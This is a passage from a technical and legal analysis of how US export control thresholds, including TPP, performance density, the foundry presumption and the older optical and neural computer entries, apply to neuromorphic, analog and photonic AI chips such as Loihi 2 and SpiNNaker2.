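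The safer course is to count each synaptic operation as one multiply-accumulate and use the width of the weight as the bit length, because the weight is the wider of the two inputs. The exporter must then double the rate, as the TPP formula requires. Using the undoubled rate in place of a datasheet's TOPS figure gives half the correct TPP.

Counting this way can overstate the chip's performance. A spiking network that represents the number 200 as 200 separate spikes needs 200 synaptic operations for a product that a digital multiplier produces in one step. An analog array that receives its inputs bit by bit also needs several steps per product, but its partial results form one 8-bit product, which the maker already counts. In a network designed for binary spikes, adding one weight is a complete operation.

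### Spikes that carry numbers

Loihi 2 can also send graded spikes, which carry an integer instead of only marking an event. *Efficient Video and Audio Processing with Loihi 2* (Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues, 2023) reports that graded spikes use an insignificant amount of extra energy compared with binary ones. If a spike of value 5 crosses a connection of weight 3, the receiving neuron's total rises by 15. The chip has to multiply to get this result, so the objection that a synaptic operation is only an addition does not apply to graded spikes.

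Graded spikes also affect the bit length. Loihi 2 uses 8-bit weights, but *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum width of the chip's messages as 32 bits. BIS bases the bit length on the longer input to the multiplication, so a literal reading puts it at 32 and makes the TPP four times as high as with 8 bits. The higher figure assumes that the chip can process 32-bit messages as fast as short ones. If it can't, the exporter should calculate a TPP for each width at that width's peak rate and use the highest.

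### Full activity and typical activity

A hypothetical chip has 1 million neurons, each with 128 outgoing connections, and runs 1,000 time steps a second. If every neuron fires at every step, the chip performs 0.128 trillion synaptic operations a second. With 8-bit weights, its TPP is 2 × 0.128 × 8, or about 2.05. If only 2% of the neurons fire at each step, the same calculation gives about 0.04.

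BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum favours the first figure. The second depends on activity, which varies with the network and its data, so it isn't really a property of the chip. *SPEAR* averages the count over a whole dataset because it differs from one input to the next. *TONUS* (2025) describes a network for tracking human poses, with a spiking part designed for Loihi 2, and reports 26 times fewer operations than in an equivalent dense network. Another network on the same chip could have a very different ratio.

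An exporter should also use the fastest step rate at which the hardware could process every connection. A rate of 1,000 steps a second suits simulations that run at roughly biological speed, but a chip may be able to go much faster. The maximum rate is harder to calculate for an asynchronous chip such as Loihi 2, whose cores have no common clock, so the maker's measured or claimed figure matters more.

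At 8 bits, a spiking chip needs 100 trillion synaptic operations a second to reach the lowest TPP threshold, 1,600. That is about 780 times the hypothetical chip's rate at full activity. Neuron updates add a negligible amount to the TPP. If each update contains one multiply-accumulate on a 24-bit running value, a million neurons at 1,000 steps a second add 0.048, slightly more than the synaptic operations contribute at 2% activity.

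### The dense-matrix instruction

BIS's instruction to ignore sparsity and use dense-matrix values lowers the performance figure for a graphics processor, but "dense" could seem to raise it for a spiking chip, which performs far more operations when every neuron fires than when few do.

In both cases, the relevant quantity is the number of operations the circuits can perform per second when there are no zeros to skip. The exporter should assume full activity and give no credit for skipped work. This is consistent with the instruction on theoretical peaks, and the two together largely determine which rate to use.

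It is still debatable whether a spiking chip processes matrices at all. Loihi 2 fits the wording fairly well because, according to Shrestha and colleagues, its cores support dense and sparse connections, among other types. A chip that only follows lists of individual connections may fall outside the dense-matrix instruction, but its exporter would still need the theoretical peak.

A formula in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) shows how far the counts can diverge. A layer of N neurons that receives input from another layer of N neurons needs

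synaptic operations per step = m × w × N²

where m is the fraction of neurons that send a message and w is the fraction of possible connections that exist. For N = 2,048, a fully active and fully connected layer needs about 4.2 million operations. If m and w are both 0.1, it needs about 42,000, a hundredth as many. The number of neuron updates barely falls, because almost every neuron still receives at least one message. Updates and message traffic can then become the bottleneck, which is why a hundredfold saving in operations doesn't make the chip a hundred times faster.

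### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel announced Hala Point, a research system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, in April 2024 and first installed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel says the system can process more than 380 trillion 8-bit synapses a second and supports up to 20 quadrillion operations a second when running conventional deep neural networks.

The first rate amounts to 0.33 trillion synaptic operations a second per chip, which gives a TPP of about 5.3 at 8 bits, or 21 if 32-bit spikes run at the same speed. The rate is plausible as a count of real work because Hala Point has up to 128 billion synapses and could update all of them about 3,000 times a second at that rate.

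The second rate comes to 17.4 TOPS per chip, for a TPP of about 139 at 8 bits. Intel states in a footnote that it measured this rate on a network with 2,048-neuron layers, pruned to about 10% of its connections, with about 10% of its neurons active. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) therefore describes the 20 quadrillion operations a second as an "equivalent". The figure apparently includes operations that a dense network would have needed but Hala Point skipped. If Intel counted two operations per multiply-accumulate, the system performed only about 100 trillion synaptic operations a second in this test, roughly a quarter of its stated maximum.

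The dense-matrix instruction therefore supports a figure of 5.3 or 21, and 139 is a sparse figure. But BIS also assumes the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so an official who saw only the headline number might start from 139. An exporter should explain the footnote in any classification request.

Loihi 2's neuron updates could add a little more to the chip's TPP. Intel reports over 240 trillion neuron operations a second for the system, or about 0.21 trillion per chip. If each operation includes one 24-bit multiply-accumulate, the chip's TPP rises by about 10.

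None of these figures brings Loihi 2 near 1,600. Even the sparse rate of 17.4 TOPS multiplied by a bit length of 32 gives only 556. The choice of rate could still matter for the milder ECCN 3A991.p, because the sparse rate is above that entry's threshold of 8 TOPS and the dense rate of 0.66 TOPS is far below it.

The choice between the dense and sparse rates could matter more for a larger chip. A Loihi 2 die measures only 31 square millimetres, according to AnandTech's *Intel and Sandia National Labs Roll Out 1.15B Neuron "Hala Point" Neuromorphic Research System*. An 800-square-millimetre chip with the same design would have a TPP of about 136 at the dense 8-bit rate and about 3,600 at the sparse one. Only the sparse figure is above a TPP threshold in 3A090.

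### SpiNNaker2 and chips from China

SpiNNaker2 is a digital chip that grew out of European brain-simulation research. Each chip has 152 processing elements, and *Fast Switching Serial and Parallel Paradigms of SNN Inference* (2024) explains that each element combines an ordinary Arm processor core with an array of 64 multiply-accumulate units. The arrays accept 8- or 16-bit operands, so their contribution to TPP can be calculated directly from the formula, without deciding whether a synaptic operation is a multiply-accumulate.

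Together, the arrays can perform 152 × 64 = 9,728 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. *Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2020) confirms the rate of 64 per cycle for one array with 8-bit operands. At a hypothetical 300 MHz, the chip has a MacTOPS of 2.9 and a TPP of 47 at 8 bits, or 93 if it keeps the same rate at 16 bits. Even then, the arrays would have to run at more than 5 GHz to reach a TPP of 1,600.

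A large installation could still have considerable total performance. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) mentions systems with up to 65,000 chips. At a TPP of 93 each, their combined TPP would be about 6 million, half the data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule. But that control applies only to items in 3A090 and related entries, and a SpiNNaker2 chip's TPP is too low for it to be included in them.

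LSMCore, a digital research chip from China's National University of Defense Technology, has a peak of 400 billion synaptic operations a second. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) compares it with other spiking processors, including the first Loihi at 37.5 billion and ODIN, a chip of less than 0.1 square millimetres, at 0.038 billion. LSMCore was the fastest in the comparison and ODIN the slowest, as their peak rates suggest. Synaptic operations a second are therefore somewhat useful as a measure of speed, at least when the differences are this large.

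China's largest announced spiking system is Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University presented in August 2025. It has 960 Darwin 3 chips, over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. These figures are capacities, so calculating TPP from them requires assuming a step rate. At 1,000 steps a second with 8-bit weights and full activity, 100 billion synapses would give a TPP of about 1.7 per chip. Even at 100 times that speed, the TPP per chip would be only about 170.

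The table lists the results for each chip. The 8-bit weights for the first Loihi and LSMCore are assumptions, as are the clock rate for SpiNNaker2 and the step rate for Darwin 3.

| Chip and basis of the rate | MacTOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Loihi, peak synaptic operations | 0.0375 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Darwin 3, 1,000 steps a second | 0.10 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Loihi 2, synaptic operations | 0.33 | 8 | 5.3 |
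| LSMCore, peak synaptic operations | 0.40 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Loihi 2, 32-bit spikes at the same rate | 0.33 | 32 | 21 |
| SpiNNaker2, arrays at 300 MHz | 2.9 | 16 | 93 |
| Loihi 2, including skipped operations | 8.7 | 8 | 139 |

### What NeuroBench measures

NeuroBench has separate tracks for algorithms and complete systems, and neither produces a theoretical peak. For algorithms, Yik and colleagues report three operation counts. The dense count includes every connection, even when the activation or weight is zero. The two effective counts, one for multiply-accumulates and one for accumulates, exclude those zeros.

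One task is to predict the movement of a monkey's fingertip from recordings of its brain. The spiking network has 96 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, which gives 96 × 50 + 50 × 2 = 4,900 dense operations per step. It needed 276 effective accumulates, while a conventional network of similar size needed 3,836 effective multiply-accumulates to predict equally well. Almost none of this difference appears in the dense counts, which are 4,900 for the spiking network and 4,704 for the conventional one.

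The effective count can also mislead. In a test of spoken-word recognition, the spiking network used about 365,000 accumulates per step, compared with 7.85 million multiply-accumulates for the conventional network. But the spiking network took 200 steps to process one second of sound, for a total of about 73 million accumulates, while the conventional network processed the whole second at once. The spiking network was also less accurate on the basic vocabulary, at 93.5% against 97.1%.

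For complete systems, Yik and colleagues measure accuracy, run time and energy use. They include data preparation, such as turning sound into spikes, and let each entrant choose a network suited to its hardware. These results are more informative to a buyer than a count of synaptic operations, but they can't be used to derive a MacTOPS value because the same chip gets a different result for every task and network.

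### Large models on spiking hardware

The best-documented language model on a spiking chip has only 370 million parameters. Abreu and colleagues adapted it to Loihi 2, using 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. They chose a design without conventional matrix multiplication. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 apart from a shared scale factor, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each activation. The weights are restricted to a few values and the activations can take many, which is the reverse of a binary spiking network.

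Researchers implemented one block of a language model on a single Loihi 2 chip. From preliminary measurements, including tests on a 32-chip system, they estimated that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for one user when running the whole model. The same model on an Nvidia H100 produced about 13 a second. At 16 bits, the 32 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 340, compared with roughly 15,800 for the H100.

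This is a weakness of TPP as a guide to single-user generation speed, but the comparison is unusually favorable to Loihi 2. A large graphics processor gets much of its speed from working on many inputs at once, and a small model serving one user leaves most of it idle. Reading an existing text of 16,000 tokens allows far more parallel work, and on that task the H100 processed about 84,600 tokens a second, compared with an estimated 6,632 for Loihi 2. The model was also weak for its size, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2, a conventional model with about 500 million parameters.

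Some work published in 2026 still addresses much smaller tasks. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes a single-chip network that represents images as combinations of a few simple patterns. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) presents the chip's multiply-accumulate arrays as accelerators for inference (the use of a network after training).

Much larger spiking models exist, but they don't depend on spiking hardware. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They trained the models on graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX, and an exporter or regulator can calculate the TPP of those processors in the usual way.

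Training on the spiking chips themselves is at an earlier stage. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* demonstrates it with a small network that learns to sort points in a two-dimensional pattern. The chips' low arithmetic rates would also be a serious obstacle to training large models. Training takes roughly three multiply-accumulates per parameter for each token, so a conventional model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2.1 × 10²² for a trillion tokens. Hala Point would take about 21 months at its full rate of 380 trillion a second, assuming training worked at 8 bits and every chip stayed busy. High sparsity could shorten that, but only if the model still learned well with most of its neurons silent.

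## Performance density, manufacturing process and the foundry presumption

A data-centre chip with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 4,800 is on the control list only if its performance density is also high enough. Performance density depends on how much of the chip's silicon comes from an advanced manufacturing process, and photonic and analog chips often use older processes for the parts that do most of the arithmetic. A separate BIS rule, which also uses the manufacturing process, requires companies that make or package chips to presume that many advanced chips are on the list unless they have specific evidence otherwise.

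### Many small chips in place of one

BIS added the performance density metric in October 2023 because buyers could get around a limit on total performance by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in Mondaq), which together could be as powerful as the restricted ones.

A hypothetical chip has a TPP of 4,800 on 800 square millimetres of advanced silicon. Its maker could divide the design into three chips of about 267 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,600. A TPP limit of 4,800 alone would not cover these smaller chips. But dividing the design reduces TPP and area in proportion, so each chip still has a performance density of 6.0 and falls under 3A090.a.2. Four chips with a TPP of 1,200 each would not be covered, because no row of the table goes below 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect all four to match the original chip, and would lose some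 performance to the traffic between them.

A maker can also lower performance density by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon, but this is expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than about 750 square millimetres of advanced silicon to stay off the list. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 3,000 square millimetres, several times the largest die that a foundry can normally print.

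### Planar and non-planar transistors

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon, with the gate on top. If the channel is very short, current leaks through the silicon below, where the gate has little influence. Non-planar transistors reduce this leakage by placing the gate on more sides of the channel. In the most common type, the FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In newer gate-all-around transistors, the gate surrounds the channel.

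Most foundries switched to FinFETs, transistors with fin-shaped channels, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation, although Intel did so at 22. These figures name generations of processes and do not measure any particular part of the transistor. Processes called 28 or 40 nanometres normally use planar transistors.

Photonic circuits gain little from smaller transistors. The wavelength of the light determines how wide a waveguide must be, usually several hundred nanometres, and a photonic die may contain no transistors. Makers can therefore use older and cheaper processes.

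Analog arrays also benefit less from advanced processes than digital logic does. Small transistors differ more from one another, which adds error to an analog sum, and many memory devices need higher programming voltages than the smallest transistors can withstand. Many designers therefore choose planar processes, although IBM made its phase-change chip on a 14-nanometre process.

### Which silicon counts

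The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines applicable die area as "all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors. This definition appears unchanged from October 2023 in the February 2025 text. BIS made a larger change in 2025 to the presumption for foundries, where it began using process generation and transistor count alongside density.

Leaving out planar silicon stops chipmakers from lowering a chip's performance density by adding silicon of that kind. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 1,800 and 300 square millimetres of non-planar silicon, for a density of 6.0. If all silicon counted, its maker could add 700 square millimetres of cheap planar silicon to the package, which would lower the density to 1.8 and take the chip off the list. Under BIS's definition, the density remains 6.0.

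The phrase "logic dies" is harder to apply to analog in-memory chips. It clearly excludes separate memory dies, but an analog array both stores weights and computes with them. If an array shares a die with digital logic, the whole die probably counts, because the definition covers all of a logic die's area. If the arrays are on a separate die, an exporter could plausibly call that die either logic or memory, and calling it logic gives the lower density.

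### One design on three kinds of silicon

A hypothetical chip marketed for data centres has a digital processing unit, a TPP of 1,800 and 600 square millimetres of logic dies. The table shows what happens as its maker moves parts of the design to separate planar dies, assuming the total area and TPP stay the same.

| Non-planar area (mm²) | Planar area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
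| 600 | 0 | 3.0 | Outside both paragraphs |
| 560 | 40 | 3.2 | 3A090.b.2 |
| 300 | 300 | 6.0 | 3A090.a.2 |
| 100 | 500 | 18 | 3A090.a.2 |
| 0 | 600 | No value | Unclear |

Moving just 40 square millimetres of the chip's area to an older process puts the chip on the control list, and moving half its area puts it in the stricter paragraph.

A density of 18 makes sense if the maker moved only the connections to memory and other chips onto the planar dies, because the 100 square millimetres of advanced silicon then does all the arithmetic. But if the planar dies contain the photonic circuits or analog arrays, they do most of the arithmetic, and the calculation divides their performance by the area of a small control die that contributes almost none of it.

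This can happen with the 100 × 100 photonic multiplier described earlier, which has a TPP of 1,600 at 8 bits. If its control logic occupies 50 square millimetres of non-planar silicon, its density is 32, more than five times the threshold for 3A090.a.2. A larger control die would lower the density without reducing the chip's performance.

This problem disappears if only the digital units of a hybrid chip count towards TPP, because the numerator and denominator of performance density would then both cover mostly digital silicon. This supports the digital-only reading, but not strongly, since BIS wrote the definition with digital chips in mind and may not have considered the result for other chips.

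### Dividing by zero

If every logic die is planar, the applicable die area is zero and the chip's performance density is undefined. BIS's definition does not address this case, so two results are plausible for the chip with a TPP of 1,800.

One reading is that an all-planar chip is outside 3A090 unless its TPP is 4,800 or more. Every row of the table except 3A090.a.1 requires a density within a certain range, and a chip without a density cannot meet that requirement.

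The other reading treats the density as unlimited. The density is 180 with 10 square millimetres of non-planar silicon and 1,800 with 1 square millimetre. An official could reason that the density passes 5.92 long before the area reaches zero, so the chip belongs in 3A090.a.2.

The wording better supports leaving the chip out, because "5.92 or more" describes a number and division by zero doesn't produce one. BIS also chose to measure only non-planar silicon, which suggests that the density thresholds are aimed at chips made on advanced processes. The weakness of this reading is that a chip with no non-planar silicon is left out, while adding a tiny non-planar control die puts the same chip in the stricter paragraph.

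The question seldom arises for ordinary digital chips, because a TPP of 1,600 is difficult to reach with planar transistors. A photonic chip can reach that figure more easily, since its speed comes from modulators and detectors. An exporter of a photonic data-centre chip with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 4,800 has good reason to ask BIS before shipping.

### Why foundries must presume

Many chip designers have no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which BIS calls a front-end fabricator. A separate company, which BIS calls an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), may then package and test the chips. Either company may have to export a chip whose TPP it can't easily verify.

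In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. By January 2025, it had concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, and designers could misstate a chip's performance. Contracts could also prevent a foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file it could be hard to work out how fast the chip would be. A customer could order dies below the warning level and have another company combine them into a controlled product.

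BIS therefore turned to the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, both of which manufacturers can check. Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, a fabricator or packager must presume that a logic chip falls under that entry if it is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or has non-planar transistors. The company must also presume that the chip was designed for data centres, so the exclusion in Note 2 for other chips does not apply.

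The process test has two alternatives, so it covers some chips that a single cut-off would miss. The presumption applies to a chip on a 22-nanometre process with fins because its transistors are non-planar. It would also apply to a chip on a planar process labelled 12 nanometres because of the label, even though none of that chip's area would count towards performance density.

The presumption applies only to companies that fabricate or package chips. A designer that receives its finished chips and sells them abroad still classifies them by TPP and performance density.

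### Overcoming the presumption

The 2025 text gives fabricators and packagers three ways to show that a chip is not in 3A090.a:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or another attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density.
- The fabricator packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries in group D:5, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
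- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The transistor limit is higher for products without high-bandwidth memory, at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS set no separate figure for 2028, so under a literal reading the limit returns to 30 billion that year. Another paragraph of the note also seems to contain a mistake. Under its wording, companies must presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* these limits, which contradicts the rest of the note.

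The company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. On a hypothetical process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die has an estimated 25 billion transistors and passes. A 300-square-millimetre die has an estimated 30 billion and fails, because the count must be below 30 billion.

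This method assumes that the maker has packed the whole die as tightly as the process allows. BIS acknowledges that the result may be much too high, so it also lets companies estimate the number from the die's manufacturing layout file. The difference could be large for an analog chip. Suppose a 400-square-millimetre die on the same process is half digital logic and half analog arrays, and the arrays hold only 10 million transistors per square millimetre. The area method gives 40 billion transistors, which is too many to pass. The layout gives 22 billion, with 20 billion in the logic and 2 billion in the arrays, so the chip passes comfortably.

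An approved designer is a company that US agencies have vetted and BIS has listed. The original list had 33 companies, including IBM, Intel and Nvidia, but not EnCharge AI, Lightmatter or Lightelligence. An authorised designer does not have to be on the list, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry the information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

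BIS intended each company's authorised status to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to keep that status, and would have lost it 180 days after applying. In a rule that took effect on 7 April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026 and kept the 180-day period.

### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers with certain foreign connections. According to National Law Review, the change applies to a designer if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer must generally be approved or authorised, however few transistors its chips have.

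Designers based in China have almost no way to overcome the presumption, because the 2025 rule bars companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country from both approved and authorised status. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and country groups A:1 and A:5, notably those in Israel, can't become authorised either and need full approval.

BIS also added a licence requirement for fabricators and packagers of certain 3A090.a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. The requirement applies regardless of destination.

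The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said it knew about the rules and would comply where they applied.

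The effects may extend well beyond AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. A source in the report said the rule affected processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. Tom's Hardware presents the 16/14-nanometre presumption as new, but the presumption dates from January 2025, and the November rule made it much harder for some designers to overcome.

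### Analog chips on new processes, photonic dies on old ones

The presumption can be far stricter than the TPP thresholds for an analog chip made on an advanced process. IBM's phase-change chip has a TPP of about 505, less than a third of the lowest threshold, but the presumption still applies if a foundry or packager exports it, because it is made on a 14-nanometre process. IBM is an approved designer, so it can overcome the presumption with its own datasheet. A German start-up with the same chip could seek authorised status or rely on the transistor count. A start-up in Singapore has had neither option since November 2026, so either it needs approval or its foundry needs a licence.

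Even if an analog chip has no "digital processing unit" and therefore falls outside 3A090, the foundry can't rebut the presumption with that argument alone. It needs one of the attestations in Note 1. The foundry might still object that a purely analog chip isn't a "logic" chip, but that objection won't work for a hybrid with digital circuits on the same die.

A photonic die on an old planar process does not trigger the presumption by itself. Packaging it with a modern control die can bring the finished product under the presumption, but the product may then overcome it too easily because its transistor count is low. The earlier 64 × 64 photonic multiplier, which processes eight vectors at once, has a TPP of 5,243. With a control die of 100 square millimetres at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the finished product has about 10 billion transistors, since the photonic part adds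 few or none. The packager can truthfully attest to a count far below 30 billion, even though 3A090.a.1 covers the chip. Overcoming the presumption doesn't change the chip's classification, so a shipment to China still needs a licence, but the packager would not learn that from the test.

If the control logic is planar too, the presumption doesn't apply. A data-centre chip of this kind with a TPP of 4,000 would also have no performance density, and would probably be outside 3A090. TSMC's reported limits on advanced packaging could still hinder Chinese designers, because photonic processors often need several dies in one package.

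## Older list entries for optical, neural and systolic array computers

A photonic or spiking chip outside ECCN 3A090 can still be on the control list because of the type of computer it belongs to. ECCN 4A004 covers systolic array, neural and optical computers, however slow they are. Governments wrote the entry long before the current generation of AI chips, and few modern accelerators fit its definitions exactly. A device that does fit can need a licence for China even if its TPP is close to zero.

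### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Like the modulator entry, 4A004 comes from the common lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's 42 members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, most of the European Union and Russia, but not China. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes the Arrangement's aim as greater transparency and responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, to prevent "destabilising accumulations". The Arrangement is not a treaty and issues no licences. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides for itself which exports to approve.

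Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement normally update the lists every December. According to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), the Arrangement published a new edition on 5 December 2025. The US list follows the same scheme as Wassenaar's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), with electronics in Category 3 and computers in Category 4. Wassenaar entry 4.A.4, for example, is ECCN 4A004 on the US list. ECCN 3A090 has no Wassenaar counterpart, because the United States introduced it alone.

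The lists descend from those of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Early Wassenaar lists had the three types of computer in 4.A.4, in the same order as today. They were probably grouped together because military researchers in the 1980s were studying all three as fast ways to process radar and sonar signals.

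The US version has barely changed since 2001. *Category 4*, a copy of the US computer entries from that year, has the same three items, no threshold, and the same exception for shipments worth up to $5,000. The main addition since then is a paragraph for machines that contain a 3A090-level chip.

### Three definitions without a threshold

The text in force in August 2026, available in the eCFR, defines each type in a technical note:

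- In a systolic array computer, the user can dynamically control "the flow and modification of the data" at the level of logic gates.
- A neural computer mimics a neuron or a group of neurons. Its distinguishing feature is a hardware capability to change the weights and numbers of its interconnections "based on previous data".
- An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements" are based on "directly coupled optical devices".

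None of the definitions specifies a speed, precision or size. A hypothetical 4 × 4 photonic multiplier running at 1 GHz with 8-bit inputs has a TPP of about 0.26, roughly one six-thousandth of the lowest threshold in 3A090, but 4A004 can still cover it if it belongs to an optical computer as defined. The entry also includes specially designed components and electronic assemblies for these computers, so a maker can't avoid it just by selling a chip or circuit board without the rest of the machine.

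### Systolic array computers

A systolic array is a grid of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours in step with a clock. To compute the weighted sum of 2, 5 and 1 with weights of 3, 1 and 4, the first unit multiplies 2 by 3 and passes on 6. The second adds 5 × 1 and passes on 11, and the third adds 1 × 4 to reach 15. The grid uses each input in many sums as it moves through, so the chip fetches it from memory less often. Google's tensor processing units, which are digital AI accelerators, multiply matrices this way.

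These accelerators have systolic arrays in the engineering sense, but they don't fit the list's definition because users can't change how the logic gates inside each multiplier handle the data. The manufacturer fixed the wiring when it made the chip, though users can still choose the weights, the inputs and the size of the matrix.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user can rearrange after manufacture, is a better match. Some FPGAs can replace part of their circuitry while the rest keeps running, which arguably gives the user dynamic control at the gate level. An exporter could answer that the user controls blocks of logic rather than individual gates, and that the word "systolic" must still limit what the entry covers. ECCN 3A001 also has a separate paragraph for field-programmable chips, with its own thresholds, which would make little sense if 4A004 covered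 every computer built from them.

Ordinary matrix units fit more naturally under another entry, ECCN 4A003 for digital computers, which expressly includes array processors and tests them by performance.

### Neural computers

An inference chip with fixed weights doesn't meet the definition of a neural computer, because it runs a network trained elsewhere and the data it processes doesn't change its weights. Loading new weights doesn't make it a neural computer either. IBM's phase-change chip, for example, can store new conductances in its arrays, but external software calculates them beforehand. An official might reply that the weights still depend on previous data, because training data determined them. That reading would cover any chip with rewritable memory, and it would make irrelevant the "hardware capability" that is supposed to distinguish a neural computer from other machines.

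A spiking processor that learns as it runs is much closer. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 3, 1 and 4, and spikes over the first two connections make it fire. Under a simple hypothetical learning rule, the chip adds 1 to the weight of each connection that helped and subtracts 1 from the others. The weights become 4, 2 and 3, so earlier data affects how the chip responds to later data.

The definition also requires the hardware to change the *numbers* of interconnections. If the third weight falls to zero, the connection no longer has any effect, and someone classifying the hardware could count that as one connection fewer. An exporter could object that the connection still exists and that the definition requires hardware that creates and removes connections. The text doesn't specify which reading is right.

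Loihi 2 has circuits for learning rules of this kind. The definition depends on what a device can do, so Loihi 2 is plausibly a neural computer, or a component of one, even if the user runs a network with fixed weights. SpiNNaker2 is less clear because its learning rules run as software on ordinary Arm cores. If software counted, the definition would also cover graphics processors, which change a network's weights during training.

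If BIS agreed that Hala Point was a neural computer, a US exporter would need a licence to send it to China, although each of its Loihi 2 chips has a TPP of only about 5, counting dense 8-bit operations. A server built from conventional digital chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would not fall under 4A004 or meet the 3A090 thresholds.

### Optical computers

A photonic matrix multiplier uses light to represent data, since the brightness or phase of each beam stands for an input. It's less clear whether its logic elements are directly coupled optical devices. In a mesh of interferometers, light travels from one element to the next without becoming an electrical signal, so the elements are directly coupled in the ordinary sense. But they aren't logic elements in the usual sense, because the beams don't switch one another as signals do in a logic gate. They only split and combine in proportions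 that the weights determine. Electronics usually handle functions in which a value has to trigger a different result, such as setting negative numbers to zero.

On this reading, Lightmatter's processor and PACE are both outside the definition, because digital chips provide their logic. A broader reading would treat whatever does the computing as the "computational logic elements", which could bring in both devices because their optics do most of the multiplying. The narrower reading seems better, because the broader one makes the word "logic" redundant. It also fits the period when the entry originated, when researchers hoped to build general-purpose computers with optical switches instead of transistors.

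The broader reading would probably cover ACCEL, whose optics do nearly all the computation, but the narrower one would not, because an electronic circuit makes the final decision about each image. The clearest example of an optical computer would be a network whose layers respond to one another entirely through light, with no detectors until the end.

Photonic quantum computers fall under a separate entry, ECCN 4A906, which sets thresholds by the number and error rate of their qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits).

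### Neural network chips and optical chips

Exporters of separate chips also have to check ECCN 3A001. Its paragraph a.9 has for many years covered "neural network integrated circuits" without defining the term or setting a performance threshold. Read literally, the phrase would include nearly every AI accelerator and the small neural processors in smartphones.

Chipmakers evidently haven't read paragraph a.9 as covering every chip that runs a neural network. Nvidia sold its A100 to Chinese customers without individual licences until the US government imposed new restrictions in 2022. Paragraph a.9 carries a national-security control that applies to China, so Nvidia can't have considered the A100 a neural network integrated circuit. BIS's later actions support this reading. It created 3A090 in 2022 to restrict AI chips that exporters could otherwise ship to China, and created 3A991.p for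 chips "not specified elsewhere" with as little as 8 TOPS. Neither entry would have been much use if a.9 already covered these chips.

The narrower reading limits a.9 to chips whose circuits imitate neurons, in line with the definition of a neural computer. It would exclude analog and photonic matrix multipliers, which carry out the same arithmetic as a digital accelerator, but could still cover spiking processors. A separately sold Loihi 2 chip fits the narrow sense of "neural network integrated circuit" about as closely as any recent device, and its low TPP would not exempt it. Its exporter should ask BIS for a classification before relying on 3A991.p or EAR99.

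Paragraph a.6, on optical integrated circuits, is easier to apply because it lists physical features, including an internal laser. A photonic chip can therefore meet a.6 even if it isn't part of an optical computer. Chips in an optical computer don't meet a.6 if their laser is outside the chip.

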